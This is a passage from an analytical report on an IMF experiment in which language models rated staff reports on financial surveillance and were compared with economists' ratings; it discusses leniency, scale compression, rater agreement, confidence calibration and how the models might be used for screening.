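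The coefficients all have the same sign for the models as for the economists, though those for o1 and GPT-5 are again smaller. In the fuller regressions, the gaps for a recent FSAP and for a specialized review nearly disappear in all four sets of ratings. Reports with a specialist on the team still get higher ratings, by 0.14 points from the economists and 0.07 to 0.11 points from the models. This is decent evidence that the models' ratings respond to real differences between reports. It doesn't prove that specialists improve reports, since the IMF may assign them to countries where there is more to write about.

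In these regressions, reports with a "well-articulated view of systemic risk" got higher ratings from everyone, by 0.58 points from the economists, 0.60 from o1, 0.77 from GPT-5 and 1.33 from GPT-4.1. This result is easy to misread because whether a report has such a view appears to be one of the yes/no questions, and the answers came from different reviewers. The economists' regression covers 322 reports, exactly the number they answered the yes/no questions for. The models' regressions cover 542 to 544, so the answers there must have come from the models themselves.

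If so, the 1.33 shows only that GPT-4.1 gave high ratings to reports in which it had found a clear view of systemic risk. Both judgments could still be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, found that when a model scores several aspects of an essay together, a general impression influences all the scores. In an exploratory test, scoring each aspect separately halved this effect. Each model in the IMF's test answered the whole questionnaire at once, so one favorable impression could have produced both the "yes" and the high rating.

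### Training text and chat training

Ganum and Atashbar suggest that the models were optimistic because they were trained on text with a positive tone, were trained to be helpful, and gave reports credit for merely mentioning a topic. They also suggest that the economists may grade reports against each other and know things that aren't in the text. Either would affect how well the economists' ratings serve as a standard for judging the models.

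The first two causes belong to different stages of training. Training on text produces a base model, which can only continue a passage, and later training to be helpful turns it into a chat model. The base model should already be lenient if the text causes the optimism, while the chat model should be more lenient than its base model if the helpfulness training does. The IMF test used only chat models, so it can't separate the two causes.

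Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, seem to provide the missing comparison. They gave 16 models from eight developers 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam. Each model estimated the probability that the student would pass and, in a separate question, the probability that the student would not. The two answers should add up to 100. From them Cho and Koshiyama calculated a score called Skew:

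Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

They count a positive Skew as optimism. Fourteen of the 16 models had one, ranging from +4.2 to +16.6, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a negative one. They then compared 11 base models with their chat versions:

| Model family | Pairs | Change in Skew from base model to chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5 | Down in all five, by 5.6 to 16.2 points |
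| Llama (Meta) | 4 | Up in all four, by 15.2 to 40.9 points |
| Gemma (Google) | 1 | Up by 53.5 points |
| Mistral | 1 | Down by 2.8 points |

Taken at face value, these results are awkward for both explanations. Six of the base models had a positive Skew and five a negative one, so the training text gave them no common lean. Chat training then pushed some families up and others down. (The Mistral comparison is especially weak, because its base model gave a usable answer only 11 percent of the time.)

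A more basic problem is that Skew doesn't measure optimism. The formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping success and failure doesn't change the result. A model that puts both at 60 percent scores +20 and counts as optimistic, though it favors neither outcome. A model that puts success at 90 percent and failure at 10 percent in every scenario scores 0 and counts as neutral.

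This matters for some of the six models whose averages Cho and Koshiyama publish. Claude Haiku 4.5 counts as optimistic, with a Skew of +6.1, but on average it rated bad outcomes more likely than good ones, at 56 percent to 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro also counts as optimistic, even though its averages were 56 percent for bad outcomes and 48 percent for good ones. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini got its high score by inflating both probabilities, but they still list it as optimistic.

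A positive Skew means that a model's numbers run high whatever it is estimating. The comparison of base and chat models is still somewhat relevant because a grader also has to put numbers on a scale. It shows that chat training can raise or lower a model's numbers, depending on the model family. It can't show whether helpfulness training makes a model judge a report more favorably.

Other evidence for the helpfulness explanation is indirect. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined how often models change an answer because of a cue in the prompt, such as a hint about what the user believes. Four of five base models did so only 0.2 to 4 percent as often as their chat versions. Chat training seems to make models much more likely to follow a suggestion. But nothing in the published description of the IMF prompt indicates that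 it contained a hint of a favorable grade.

A slightly more relevant study, *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), had chat models play people with selfish and antisocial attitudes. The models still leaned toward kind interpretations, though less strongly on some measures, and the study attributes this to chat training. A model that can't fully play a nasty person may also have trouble grading harshly, but the study didn't test grading.

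The two training stages may be impossible to separate cleanly. During chat training, developers often use a reward model, a second model that scores candidate answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models. Those built on Llama favored words about agency, and those built on Gemma favored words about communion, even when both had the same preference data and training process. The difference traced back to the base models. A positive tone in the pretraining text could therefore reach the chat model through the reward model used in chat training.

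### Lenient and harsh graders

Studies of models as graders are a better guide than forecasts about exams and startups, because judging the quality of a text differs from predicting events. If chat training generally made models lenient, chat models should give higher grades than people in most of these studies, but they don't.

Rangel and Davalos had 18 models with downloadable weights grade 1,000 essays by American school students on a scale from 1 to 6. Twelve of the models gave lower average scores than the human graders. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave the lowest, averaging 0.49 points below the humans, and the larger gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.38 points below. Yet gpt-oss-120b had a positive Skew in *OptimismBench*, which counts as optimism in that test.

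Results were also mixed for national exam essays. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), some models gave higher scores than the human graders and others gave lower ones. Two Gemini models graded more harshly than the humans on ninth-grade essays but not on twelfth-grade ones.

*Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) is a counterexample from finance, which is closer to the IMF's subject. It compared a model's grades with a certified human grader's on 989 essay answers to questions from the third level of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam. The human gave 5.6 points more on average. Other models wrote these answers to set questions, so grading them was probably more like checking than judging a country report overall would be.

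Reviews of research papers are a closer match in length and difficulty. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, gave 300 machine learning papers to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with identical instructions. Gemini was lenient throughout. Its median score for papers the conference had rejected was 6 out of 10, compared with 4 for the human reviewers. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored rejected papers much as the humans did, but scored the best papers lower than the humans did. Skew puts GPT-5.4 and Gemini in the wrong order, with GPT-5.4 far more "optimistic" (+10.0) than Gemini (+4.2).

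GPT-4o, the most lenient model in the IMF test, was also lenient in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), where it reviewed papers submitted to three machine learning conferences without being told to be kind or harsh. It gave scores of 6 or 7 almost regardless of quality. At one conference, where the scale runs from 1 to 10, its scores for papers written without much AI help averaged 1.6 points higher than the human reviewers' scores. Among accepted papers, the difference was only 0.7 points.

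The same model was strict on a different task. Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the finished reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide which to accept. It accepted 44, while the conference had accepted 107. A general tendency to avoid criticism can't easily explain both the high ratings and the low number of acceptances. It seems more likely that the wording of the task and the labels on the scale affect how strict a model's judgments are.

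Graders can also rank work equally well but differ greatly in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* found two models whose scores followed human scores equally closely but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Upgrading to a newer version within a model family shifted scores by up to 13 percent of the scale, equivalent to about 0.4 points on the IMF's scale from 1 to 4 (calculated here). The next model the IMF tries could therefore be harsher than the economists.

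### Why ratings bunch together

Models compress the scale much more consistently than they grade leniently. All 18 models that Rangel and Davalos tested compressed it. The median model's scores had 62 percent of the spread of the human graders' scores, which is within the range estimated above for o1 and GPT-5. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans had given a 6, and 2.15 to those that humans had given a 1. In the research paper reviews, none of the three models used the lowest or highest score, though human reviewers used both.

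Prompts may not correct this compression. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found compression in every model from three developers, and it persisted despite prompts designed to counteract it. The paper also warns that checking one model's mark with a second model, or a panel of models, may reinforce the error because the models compress marks in the same way.

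Rangel and Davalos doubt that any one training procedure is responsible for the compression of ratings, since it appeared in every model family and size. Uncertainty alone would produce it. If a grader can't tell whether a report deserves a 2.0 or a 3.6, a rating of 2.8 can't be off by more than 0.8, while either extreme could be off by 1.6. A grader who often faces this choice and wants to avoid large errors will give many ratings near the middle.

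Compression can also produce optimism without any separate cause. In the invented example, moving each of the economists' ratings halfway toward 3.6 gives exactly the ratings in the last column. The weakest report's rating rises from 1.8 to 2.7, the strongest's stays at 3.6, and the average rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Explaining the optimism of models like o1, whose ratings cluster in the upper middle, may therefore mean explaining why they cluster there rather than around the economists' average.

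### Credit for mentioning a topic

The third explanation could answer that question. Staff reports follow common guidance, so most of them probably say something about banks, risks and financial policy. If a model gives reports credit for mentioning these subjects, few will get a very low rating. The ratings will also be close together, because reports differ less in whether they mention a subject than in how well they analyze it. The weakest reports, which mention these subjects but analyze them poorly, will gain the most.

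The best direct evidence comes from question A28, where the models often counted brief mentions of other financial policies. But A28 is a yes/no question, so a model might count mentions there and still weigh quality in its ratings.

In the regressions, the number of "yes" answers and the year effects together account for 48 to 55 percent of the variation in the three models' ratings, but only 39 percent of the variation in the economists'. The models may be grading by counting topics. A model's general impression of a report could also produce this result by influencing all its answers, since the models' ratings are probably being compared with their own "yes" answers.

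The size of the effect gives the explanation little support. Each additional "yes" is associated with a rating 0.08 points higher from GPT-4.1, the same as from the economists. For GPT-5 and o1, the increases are 0.05 and 0.04 points, about what we would expect given their narrower range of ratings.

Models' ratings of research papers show the predicted pattern of errors. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), models gave at least a 3 to papers that human reviewers had rated 2.5 or below, and their ratings were closer to the humans' for papers rated 7 or above. But anything that compressed ratings toward a high center would produce the same pattern.

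A study of essay grading offers weak evidence against the explanation that models reward the mere presence of a topic. A grader who did that should favor longer essays, which usually have room for more points. Rangel and Davalos found that human scores followed length much more closely than the models' scores did, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.42. The models overrated short essays and underrated long ones. The evidence is weak because length is only a rough stand-in for the number of topics.

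Economists could settle much of this by taking a few dozen staff reports and adding to each a paragraph that names systemic risk, bank capital and mortgage limits without analyzing any of them. If the models' ratings rose and the economists' didn't, the models would be rating reports higher just for mentioning these topics.

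## Whether the economists' ratings are the right standard

Calling a model "accurate" when it agrees with the economists depends on a short argument:

1. The economists' rating measures the quality of a report.
2. The model's rating differs from the economists'.
3. Therefore the model's rating is wrong.

The second step is true, since even o1, the most accurate model on the 2024 ratings, disagreed with the economists on 33 of 133 reports. The first step is more doubtful. Ganum and Atashbar rely on it when they treat a high rating from the economists as an "actual" positive, but they write in their conclusions that the human benchmark "is not a context-free objective standard". The economists may know things that the text doesn't contain, and they may grade reports against each other. Two economists might also give the same report different ratings.

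### What economists know beyond the text

IMF economists who grade staff reports are grading their colleagues' work and may know a good deal about how it was written. Takagi (2018), in *IMF Bilateral Financial Surveillance*, describes an internal review from 2017 that used the same 1-to-4 scale and three areas. The average rating fell from 2.7 in 2016 to 2.5 in 2017, mostly because of countries new to the macrofinancial effort. The reviewers' explanations included less help from specialist departments, competition from other initiatives and high staff turnover. A reader would learn little of this from the staff reports. The review shows that people at the IMF have such knowledge, but not that it influenced their ratings.

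Outside knowledge is especially useful for judging an omission. The IMF's 2021 background paper on systemic risk lists the elements of a good analysis but warns that they are not a checklist and that teams should concentrate on what matters for the country. According to Takagi, staff working on Japan concentrated on the wider economy for several years because the financial system was in no evident immediate danger. A grader who knows only what the report contains can't easily tell a sensible choice like this from an oversight.

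But the economists' private knowledge doesn't obviously explain why the models' ratings were mostly higher than theirs, since it could raise a rating as easily as lower it. The IMF allows market-sensitive information to be deleted from staff reports before publication, and the models read the published versions. If the economists read the originals, they sometimes saw more analysis than the models did, which should nearly always have raised their ratings.

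A better argument that outside knowledge mostly lowers ratings is that authors present their own work favorably, and it takes knowledge of the field to see that a result is minor. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026), which compared models with academics as reviewers of research articles, makes both points. One academic judged that an article's results were useful locally but unlikely to interest anyone elsewhere. The models noticed some of the article's limitations but still praised it. Similarly, if a country team writes that the risks to the banks are contained, someone who knows the banks may have reason to doubt it.

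Even if this accounts for much of the gap, it doesn't make the models' ratings more useful. The IMF wants to find weak reports, and a model that lacks the information to recognize one will pass it. But if missing information is the cause, the IMF can supply it. Ganum and Atashbar call for research to separate the models' bias from the economists' wider knowledge, but don't propose a design. One test would be to give the model the country's previous staff report and its latest FSAP, and see whether its ratings move toward the economists'. Another would be to have economists from outside the IMF grade the published text alone.

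Takagi did something like the second test. Takagi read three staff reports for each of 40 countries, from around 2011, 2014 and 2017, and counted the paragraphs that explicitly linked finance to the wider economy. Only 3.2 percent did. Of the 120 reports, 36 had no such paragraph and another 30 had just one. Most of the links were "pro forma", with no supporting analysis. The economists rated 27 percent of the 2017 reports high and o1 rated 78 percent high, so Takagi's findings fit the economists' ratings much better. This isn't conclusive, because Takagi counted only explicit links and didn't judge whether each report's coverage was appropriate. Still, a reader can evidently form a low opinion of these reports from the text alone.

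### Grading on a curve

Ganum and Atashbar also suggest that economists may "grade on a curve", spreading their ratings to reflect how the reports compare, while the model sees one report at a time. If an economist grades ten good reports, the weakest might get a 2.4 because it is clearly the worst of the ten. A model that reads it alone might give it a 3.2 because it covers what the prompt asks for. Neither rating is a mistake, because the economist is comparing the report with the other nine and the model is comparing it with a written standard.

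The economists can't have graded on a strict curve. A fixed curve within each year would have kept the share of high ratings steady, but that share rose from 19 percent in 2019 to 54 percent in 2024. A separate curve for each income group would have removed the 0.77-point gap between advanced economies and low-income countries. The economists may have made looser comparisons with other reports they remembered, which is harder to rule out.

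A curve also can't explain all the disagreement, because it changes the ratings without changing the order of the reports. If it were the only difference, some cutoff for the model's ratings would reproduce the economists' division into high and low. No cutoff does this for o1 in 2024. Raising o1's cutoff would remove some of the 26 reports that only o1 rated high, but it wouldn't add any of the 7 that only the economists rated high. Lowering the cutoff could add those 7 but would keep all 26. So o1 and the economists must have ranked some of the reports differently.

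Relative grades would also be a poor standard for one purpose of the review, which is to check whether the IMF's guidance has worked. If every staff report improved by the same amount, the grades would stay the same.

### How often two economists would agree

Ganum and Atashbar don't report how many economists graded each report, or how often two economists gave the same report the same rating. Economists would probably disagree on some ratings, because it is unclear where macrofinancial issues end and ordinary financial ones begin. Takagi counted links rather than issues partly for this reason.

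Disagreement among economists limits the score any model can get. Suppose every report is either high or low in quality, and an economist judges 85 reports out of 100 correctly. A perfect model would match the economist on those 85 and be marked wrong on the 15 the economist misjudged. A second, equally accurate economist would score lower than the perfect model. The two economists would both be right on about 72 reports and both wrong on about 2, so they would agree on only 74 or 75.

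The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of skill. The last column gives the true accuracy of a model that matches the economist 75 percent of the time, as o1 did in 2024. The figures in the table are this report's own calculations.

| Reports the economist judges correctly | Match rate of a perfect model | Match rate of an equally good economist | True accuracy of a model that matches 75% |
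|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90.5% | 78% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 81% |
| 85% | 85% | 74.5% | 86% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 92% |

The published results are consistent with three different conclusions about o1, depending on how often the economists are right. If they are right 95 percent of the time, o1 is much worse than they are. If they are right 85 percent of the time, o1 is about as good as a second economist, and if they are right 80 percent of the time, it is better.

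The calculation assumes that the model and the economist make mistakes independently. If smooth writing misleads both, they will agree on some wrong answers, and the model's score will overstate its accuracy. The limit also matters less if several economists agreed on each rating, because some of their mistakes would cancel out.

On the same assumption, o1's score also shows that the economists were fairly consistent. No model can match the economists' ratings more often than those ratings are right, so a match rate of 75 percent means the economists are right on at least 75 percent of reports. Two economists would then agree on at least 62.5 percent of reports.

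Random disagreement among economists could explain part of the models' shortfall from 100 percent agreement, but not their leniency. When two economists with the same standards disagree, each should be the more generous one about half the time. But o1 was more generous on 26 of the 33 reports where it and the economists fell on different sides of the line, and GPT-5 on 35 of 37. A split at least as uneven as o1's would happen by chance less than once in 700 tries (calculated here).

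### Agreement among other experts

The closest evidence about economists is a very small test in *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), which asked three economists to predict what published studies had found, such as whether a policy raised or lowered employment. On five questions that all three answered, they agreed 73 percent of the time, but their answers were right only 47 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 87 percent when they also saw the result of a related study, and fell to 33 percent when that result had been deliberately falsified. Five questions per task are too few to predict how IMF economists would do, but the first result suggests that even if they agreed with each other on most reports, they could share the same mistake.

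There is far more data on peer review in science. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of how well reviewers of the same manuscript agreed, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.17, compared with 0.49 between o1 and the IMF's economists in 2024.

The IMF's economists answer the same questionnaire under the same guidance, while editors often choose reviewers for their different expertise. Even the minimum agreement between two economists, 62.5 percent, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.25 if high and low ratings are equally common. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that o1 agrees with the economists more than they agree with each other.

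One of the lowest figures comes from a choice much like the IMF's division into high and low. *Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* examined 5,881 reviews of 2,264 manuscripts and found a kappa of 0.11 on whether to reject. Since 28 percent of the reviews recommended rejection, two reviewers would have agreed about 64 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent by chance (this report's calculation).

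Other studies have found more agreement between reviewers, and they suggest where IMF economists might disagree most. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports that reviewers at a German medical journal agreed substantially about which manuscripts to accept but not about which to reject. It also argues that Cohen's kappa makes peer review look less reliable than it is. The models in the IMF test also had difficulty with weak reports. If the economists disagree mainly about those reports too, some of the models' apparent failures may be cases where a second economist would also have disagreed with the first.

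How often reviewers agree also depends on the cutoff. In 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge some of the same papers independently. If the conference had accepted only its top tiers, the committees would have chosen 29 and 25 of these papers, with 3 in common, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023). But when borderline acceptances and rejections counted as agreement, the committees' recommendations conflicted on only 16 percent of papers. Two IMF economists could also give most reports similar ratings, but often with one rating above 3 and the other below it.

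### Matching the experts by guessing

A model can also give the same rating as an expert without having evaluated the work. Langfeldt and colleagues used 58 journal articles that staff in an information science department at the University of Sheffield had submitted for internal review. Two colleagues read each article, and a management team decided its final rating on a four-level scale. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored each article 30 times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

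The models' scores correlated moderately with the department's ratings, and they did about as well from the title and abstract alone as from the full text. The full text contains the methods, data and results that a reviewer needs to judge an article's rigor, so the models should have done better with it if they had evaluated that material. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models were guessing, probably from learned patterns in what good research tends to look like. When GPT-4o was given only an abstract, it sometimes criticized the article for leaving out details that were in the full text.

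"Guessing" may be slightly too strong a word. An abstract can contain evidence of quality, especially when a journal's reviewers have already checked the article. And 58 articles are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the full text. Still, the models in this study got little measurable help from most of what the human reviewers had read.

A similar test on staff reports would be easy to run. The model would get only the staff appraisal at the end of each report, with the country's name removed. If it still classified about 75 percent of reports correctly, its ratings of complete reports would probably depend little on the analysis in them. The third rating would be the most revealing, because it is hard to judge whether advice follows from the risks without reading about the risks. A stricter test would give the model only the country's income group and the length of the report. The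 model might still score fairly well, because the economists' ratings tend to follow country income.

### Ranking, reference reports and types of disagreement

Ganum and Atashbar propose three ways to improve the comparison. One is to have the model rank several reports at once, which would imitate grading on a curve. The Sheffield results support this idea. Gemini returned a score of 3 in 95 percent of its runs when given the articles as PDFs, and Langfeldt and colleagues consider individual scores almost useless until converted into ranks.

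Ranking has its own problems. A report's rank depends on which others are in the batch, and one has to come last even if all of them are good. Comparing every pair of reports from 2024 would stop ranks from depending on the batch but take 8,778 comparisons (calculated here), so the IMF would probably need small, overlapping batches.

Another proposal is to build a library of "gold standard" reports from earlier years. A program would find suitable ones and add them to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation), extending the few-shot examples that the newer models already received. The library should also include weak reports, since the models have more trouble recognizing those. These examples would teach the model the economists' standard, which helps if that standard is sound but doesn't test whether it is.

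The last proposal is to sort the disagreements into types, such as factual differences, optimistic ratings and different readings of an open-ended question. The dispute over brief mentions of fintech or deposit insurance in question A28 would belong to the third type. Sorting would show which questions suit a model and which need clearer wording. But calling a rating "optimistic" assumes that the economist was right. It would be fairer to have another economist settle each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the model, and to allow that the first economist may have made a mistake.

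None of these proposals would measure how consistent the economists are, although the IMF has used a procedure that could. For its 2021 background paper, the IMF defined what counted as a well-articulated view of systemic risk, then had at least two assessors review each staff report independently "to reduce possible subjectivity". The paper's description of its method doesn't include how often the assessors agreed.

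To measure how often its economists agree, the IMF would need a second economist to grade a random sample of reports without seeing the first ratings. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes an earlier NeurIPS experiment in which about a tenth of the submissions, 170 of 1,678, went to two committees. A tenth of the 133 staff reports from 2024 would be only 13, which is too few. If the true agreement rate were around 75 percent, regrading 50 reports would measure it to within about 12 percentage points, and regrading all 133 to within about 7 (calculated here).

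## Using a model in a real review

Ganum and Atashbar see the model as a "capable, but supervised, partner" for economists, not a replacement. It would give a preliminary rating or a second opinion for an economist to check. A second opinion can be useful without being right every time, but it shouldn't change when someone asks for it again. Economists also need some way to tell which answers to doubt, and checking the model's work has to take less time than doing the review without it.

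### Asking the same model twice

Ganum and Atashbar describe their repeat runs as showing "a high degree of practical consistency". That is reasonable for the yes/no answers but generous for the ratings, since about one GPT-4.1 rating in six moved across the threshold of 3 between runs. A team whose report went from high to low on a second run would want to know why, since neither the report nor the instructions had changed.

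GPT-4o's ratings look steadier than GPT-4.1's, with 88 percent staying on the same side of the line between high and lower ratings, compared with 83 percent. This is probably because GPT-4o rated almost everything high, including 127 of the 133 reports from 2024. GPT-4.1 rated 92 of them high. Random ratings with the same shares of high ratings would match on about 91 percent of reports for GPT-4o and 57 percent for GPT-4.1 (both calculated here). If the 35 repeated reports were similar to the 133, GPT-4o's 88 percent is about what chance would produce, while GPT-4.1's 83 percent is well above it.

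There are no figures on how much o1's or GPT-5's answers vary when the same test is repeated, but a later OpenAI model was consistent on a different task. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers of particular companies and predict how optimistic each had said they were about the US economy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They ran each of 6,075 cases three times. About 96 percent of the variation in the predictions was between cases, and repeated predictions for the same case typically varied by 2.2 points.

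An equivalent variation on the IMF's scale would be about 0.07 points (calculated here), so few ratings would cross 3 unless they were already very close to it. The predictions were probably easier to repeat than a rating of a staff report, because the prompt often included the same executive's past answers and the model's own earlier predictions.

Graham and colleagues used the average of the three runs, and the IMF could do the same with its ratings. Averaging would make the ratings more consistent, but it wouldn't correct a model's leniency.

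### Deciding which answers to doubt

Ganum and Atashbar suggest that reviewers could use the models' confidence scores to decide which answers to check first. On average, the scores compare with the match rates on the yes/no questions as follows:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Match rate, 2024 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81% | 80.6% | about 0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 76.3% | 10 points |
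| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 81.3% | 7 points |

o1's average confidence almost exactly matched how often it agreed with the economists. But a correct average doesn't help a reviewer find the wrong answers. Suppose two models each answer 40 questions and get 32 right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 80. The second gives 90 to 30 answers, of which 27 are right, and 50 to the other 10, of which 5 are right. Both have an average confidence of 80 and are right 80 percent of the time.

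An economist with time to check 10 answers would find 5 of the second model's 8 mistakes by checking the answers with the lowest confidence scores. The first model's scores don't show which answers are likely to be wrong, so the economist would have to pick 10 at random and would find 2 mistakes on average.

A model's confidence scores are calibrated if answers given a confidence of 80 are right 80 percent of the time, and they discriminate if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that if every answer gets the same score, equal to the model's overall accuracy, the scores are perfectly calibrated but don't discriminate at all.

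In the IMF test, the models' confidence was slightly lower on open-ended questions, where they also agreed with the economists less often. It was high on routine subjects such as banking sector weaknesses and the use of financial soundness indicators. This pattern is a good but weak sign that the confidence scores are useful, because the IMF already knows from the match rates which questions are hard. The scores would be more useful if, within a single question, they were lower for the reports the model got wrong. Ganum and Atashbar could check this by comparing match rates for high-confidence and low-confidence answers to the same question.

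Studies of other tasks disagree about how well a model's stated confidence predicts its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong positive relationship between the two. The models were still overconfident overall, with average confidence of 88 percent and accuracy of 79 percent, which is close to GPT-5's result in the IMF test. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) generally found no clear difference between models' confidence in right and wrong answers.

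*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports the least encouraging result. It tested six leading models on the narrow task in its title, and for five of them, confidence either was unrelated to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. The study also found large and reliable differences in average confidence between models, so a score was a better guide to which model had produced it than to whether the answer was right. Judging an author's age has little in common with reviewing a staff report, but the IMF figures fit that pattern, since GPT-4.1 was more confident than o1 and matched the economists less often.

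Picking the most accurate model may not solve the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate one was not the best calibrated.

An easy improvement would be to ask for the score in a separate conversation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it was their own than when it came from the user. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the user gave the answer but as high as 60 percent when the model did.

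Another option is to ignore stated confidence and look for answers that change between runs. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's behavioral consistency was more than twice as good as its stated confidence at separating answers with different chances of being right. The two signals had nearly the same calibration error, so comparing averages would have missed the difference. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the study's pooled figures use different questions for each signal.

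Judging by the repeat runs, about half of the yes/no answers that GPT-4.1 changes between two runs would be mismatches in any one run, compared with about a quarter of all its answers, so the changed answers are worth checking. But an economist who checked only those would miss about 8 of the 9 or 10 mismatches in a typical report, because GPT-4.1 would give the same answer in both runs (calculated here from the 2024 match rate). More runs might reveal a few more mismatches, but not those caused by a stable misunderstanding, such as counting any mention of deposit insurance as coverage of other financial policies.

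### Reading the low-rated reports first

For screening, the useful question is how far an economist can rely on a model's low ratings and its high ratings separately. The counts for 2024 give the following results, where "weak" means that the economists rated the report below 3 (calculated here):

| Model | Reports it rated low | Of these, weak | Share of its low ratings that were right | Share of the 61 weak reports it found |
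|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 6 | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41 | 32 | 78% | 52% |
| o1 | 42 | 35 | 83% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 28 | 26 | 93% | 43% |

A low rating from o1 or GPT-5 is a good reason to read a report. Overall, 46 percent of reports were weak, compared with 83 percent of those o1 rated low and 93 percent of those GPT-5 rated low. o1's low ratings were also reliable in the two previous years. Economists agreed with all 23 of them in 2022 and 36 of 40 in 2023, although o1 found only 43 percent of the weak reports in 2022 and 57 percent in 2023.

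A high rating from a model is a poor reason to skip a report. The economists judged 26 of the 91 reports that o1 rated high to be weak, and 35 of the 105 that GPT-5 rated high. If they had read only the reports that o1 rated low, they would have saved two-thirds of the work but missed 26 of the 61 weak reports that the review is meant to find.

It is also much worse for o1 to rate a weak report too high than to rate a good one too low. If nobody reads the weak report, its weakness stays hidden until at least the next consultation, whereas an economist spends some time on the good one and raises its rating.

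Using the model to set the reading order avoids that risk but saves little work. Suppose the IMF wants to find 55 of the 61 weak reports, or about 90 percent. Economists reading in random order would need to read about 120 of the 133 reports. If they began with the 42 that o1 rated low, they would find 35 weak reports, but would then have to read about 70 of the others to find the remaining 20. The total would be about 112, or eight fewer than in random order (calculated here).

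Reading the remaining reports in order of o1's rating, lowest first, might save more. Raising the model's cutoff, for example so that economists read every report it rated below 3.4, might also save more. The paper doesn't list individual ratings, so only the IMF can test these ideas. For now, the main benefit of screening is that economists find many of the weak reports early, which matters if they don't have time to read every report.

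### What quotations can and can't prove

Ganum and Atashbar write that requiring quotations and justifications made the model "show its work". Without the quotations and justifications, they would have known that the models and the economists disagreed on the question about other financial policies, but not why.

*Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, by Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, lists traceability as an advantage of systems that answer from a chosen set of documents, because users can see which sources an answer came from. It also describes careful human oversight and testing as critical for more autonomous AI systems.

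Quotations are most useful for checking a "yes", because an economist can read one passage and decide whether it supports the answer. A wrong "no" is much harder to catch, because no quotation can prove that something is missing and the economist would have to search the whole report. On the climate question, wrong "no" answers were the newer models' main problem.

An undeserved high rating is also hard to catch. The model can support it with an accurate quotation from a good discussion of house prices, which won't show that the report gives no advice on mortgage lending. A low rating usually comes with a specific complaint, such as the lack of that advice, which an economist can check. Quotations therefore most easily expose mistaken "yes" answers and unfair low ratings, but the models' most common error on the ratings was to rate weak reports too high.

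The prompt could instead ask the model to list each risk in the report and quote both the passage that describes it and the advice that addresses it. If the model quoted no advice for a risk, the economist would know to look for that advice in the report. The list could still omit a risk, but it would be harder for the model to give a high rating for linking risks to advice without showing the links.

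### How much time it might save

Ganum and Atashbar write that models could help save time, but they didn't measure the saving. The closest evidence comes from a small experiment at the Federal Reserve. In *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation*, Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2025) asked three financial analysts to answer questions about nine large European banks using the banks' public documents.

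The analysts answered some questions using only the documents and a text search. For others, they had to accept the first answer from an AI tool based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At least two weeks later, they returned to this second group and could ask the tool follow-up questions or consult the documents. The researchers compared all the answers with those of an earlier team that had reviewed its work thoroughly.

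| | Without AI | First AI answer | AI with follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 4.0 minutes | 0.3 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Answers that agreed with the earlier team's | 52.9% | 58.9% | 65.9% |
| Agreement on yes/no questions | 62.5% | 76.6% | 84.4% |
| Agreement on questions with set categories | 29.2% | 35.9% | 40.9% |

The analysts were faster with AI and agreed with the earlier team more often. The gains in agreement were largest on yes/no questions and smaller on categories, which often called for judgment. Similarly, the models in the IMF test did better on yes/no questions than on ratings.

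The figure of 0.3 minutes can't be right, because the researchers recorded any time under a minute as half a minute. The three analysts' averages suggest about 0.6 minutes (calculated here), which is still a large saving. The analysts reported their own times, and they had already seen the questions used in the follow-up condition, which gave that condition an advantage.

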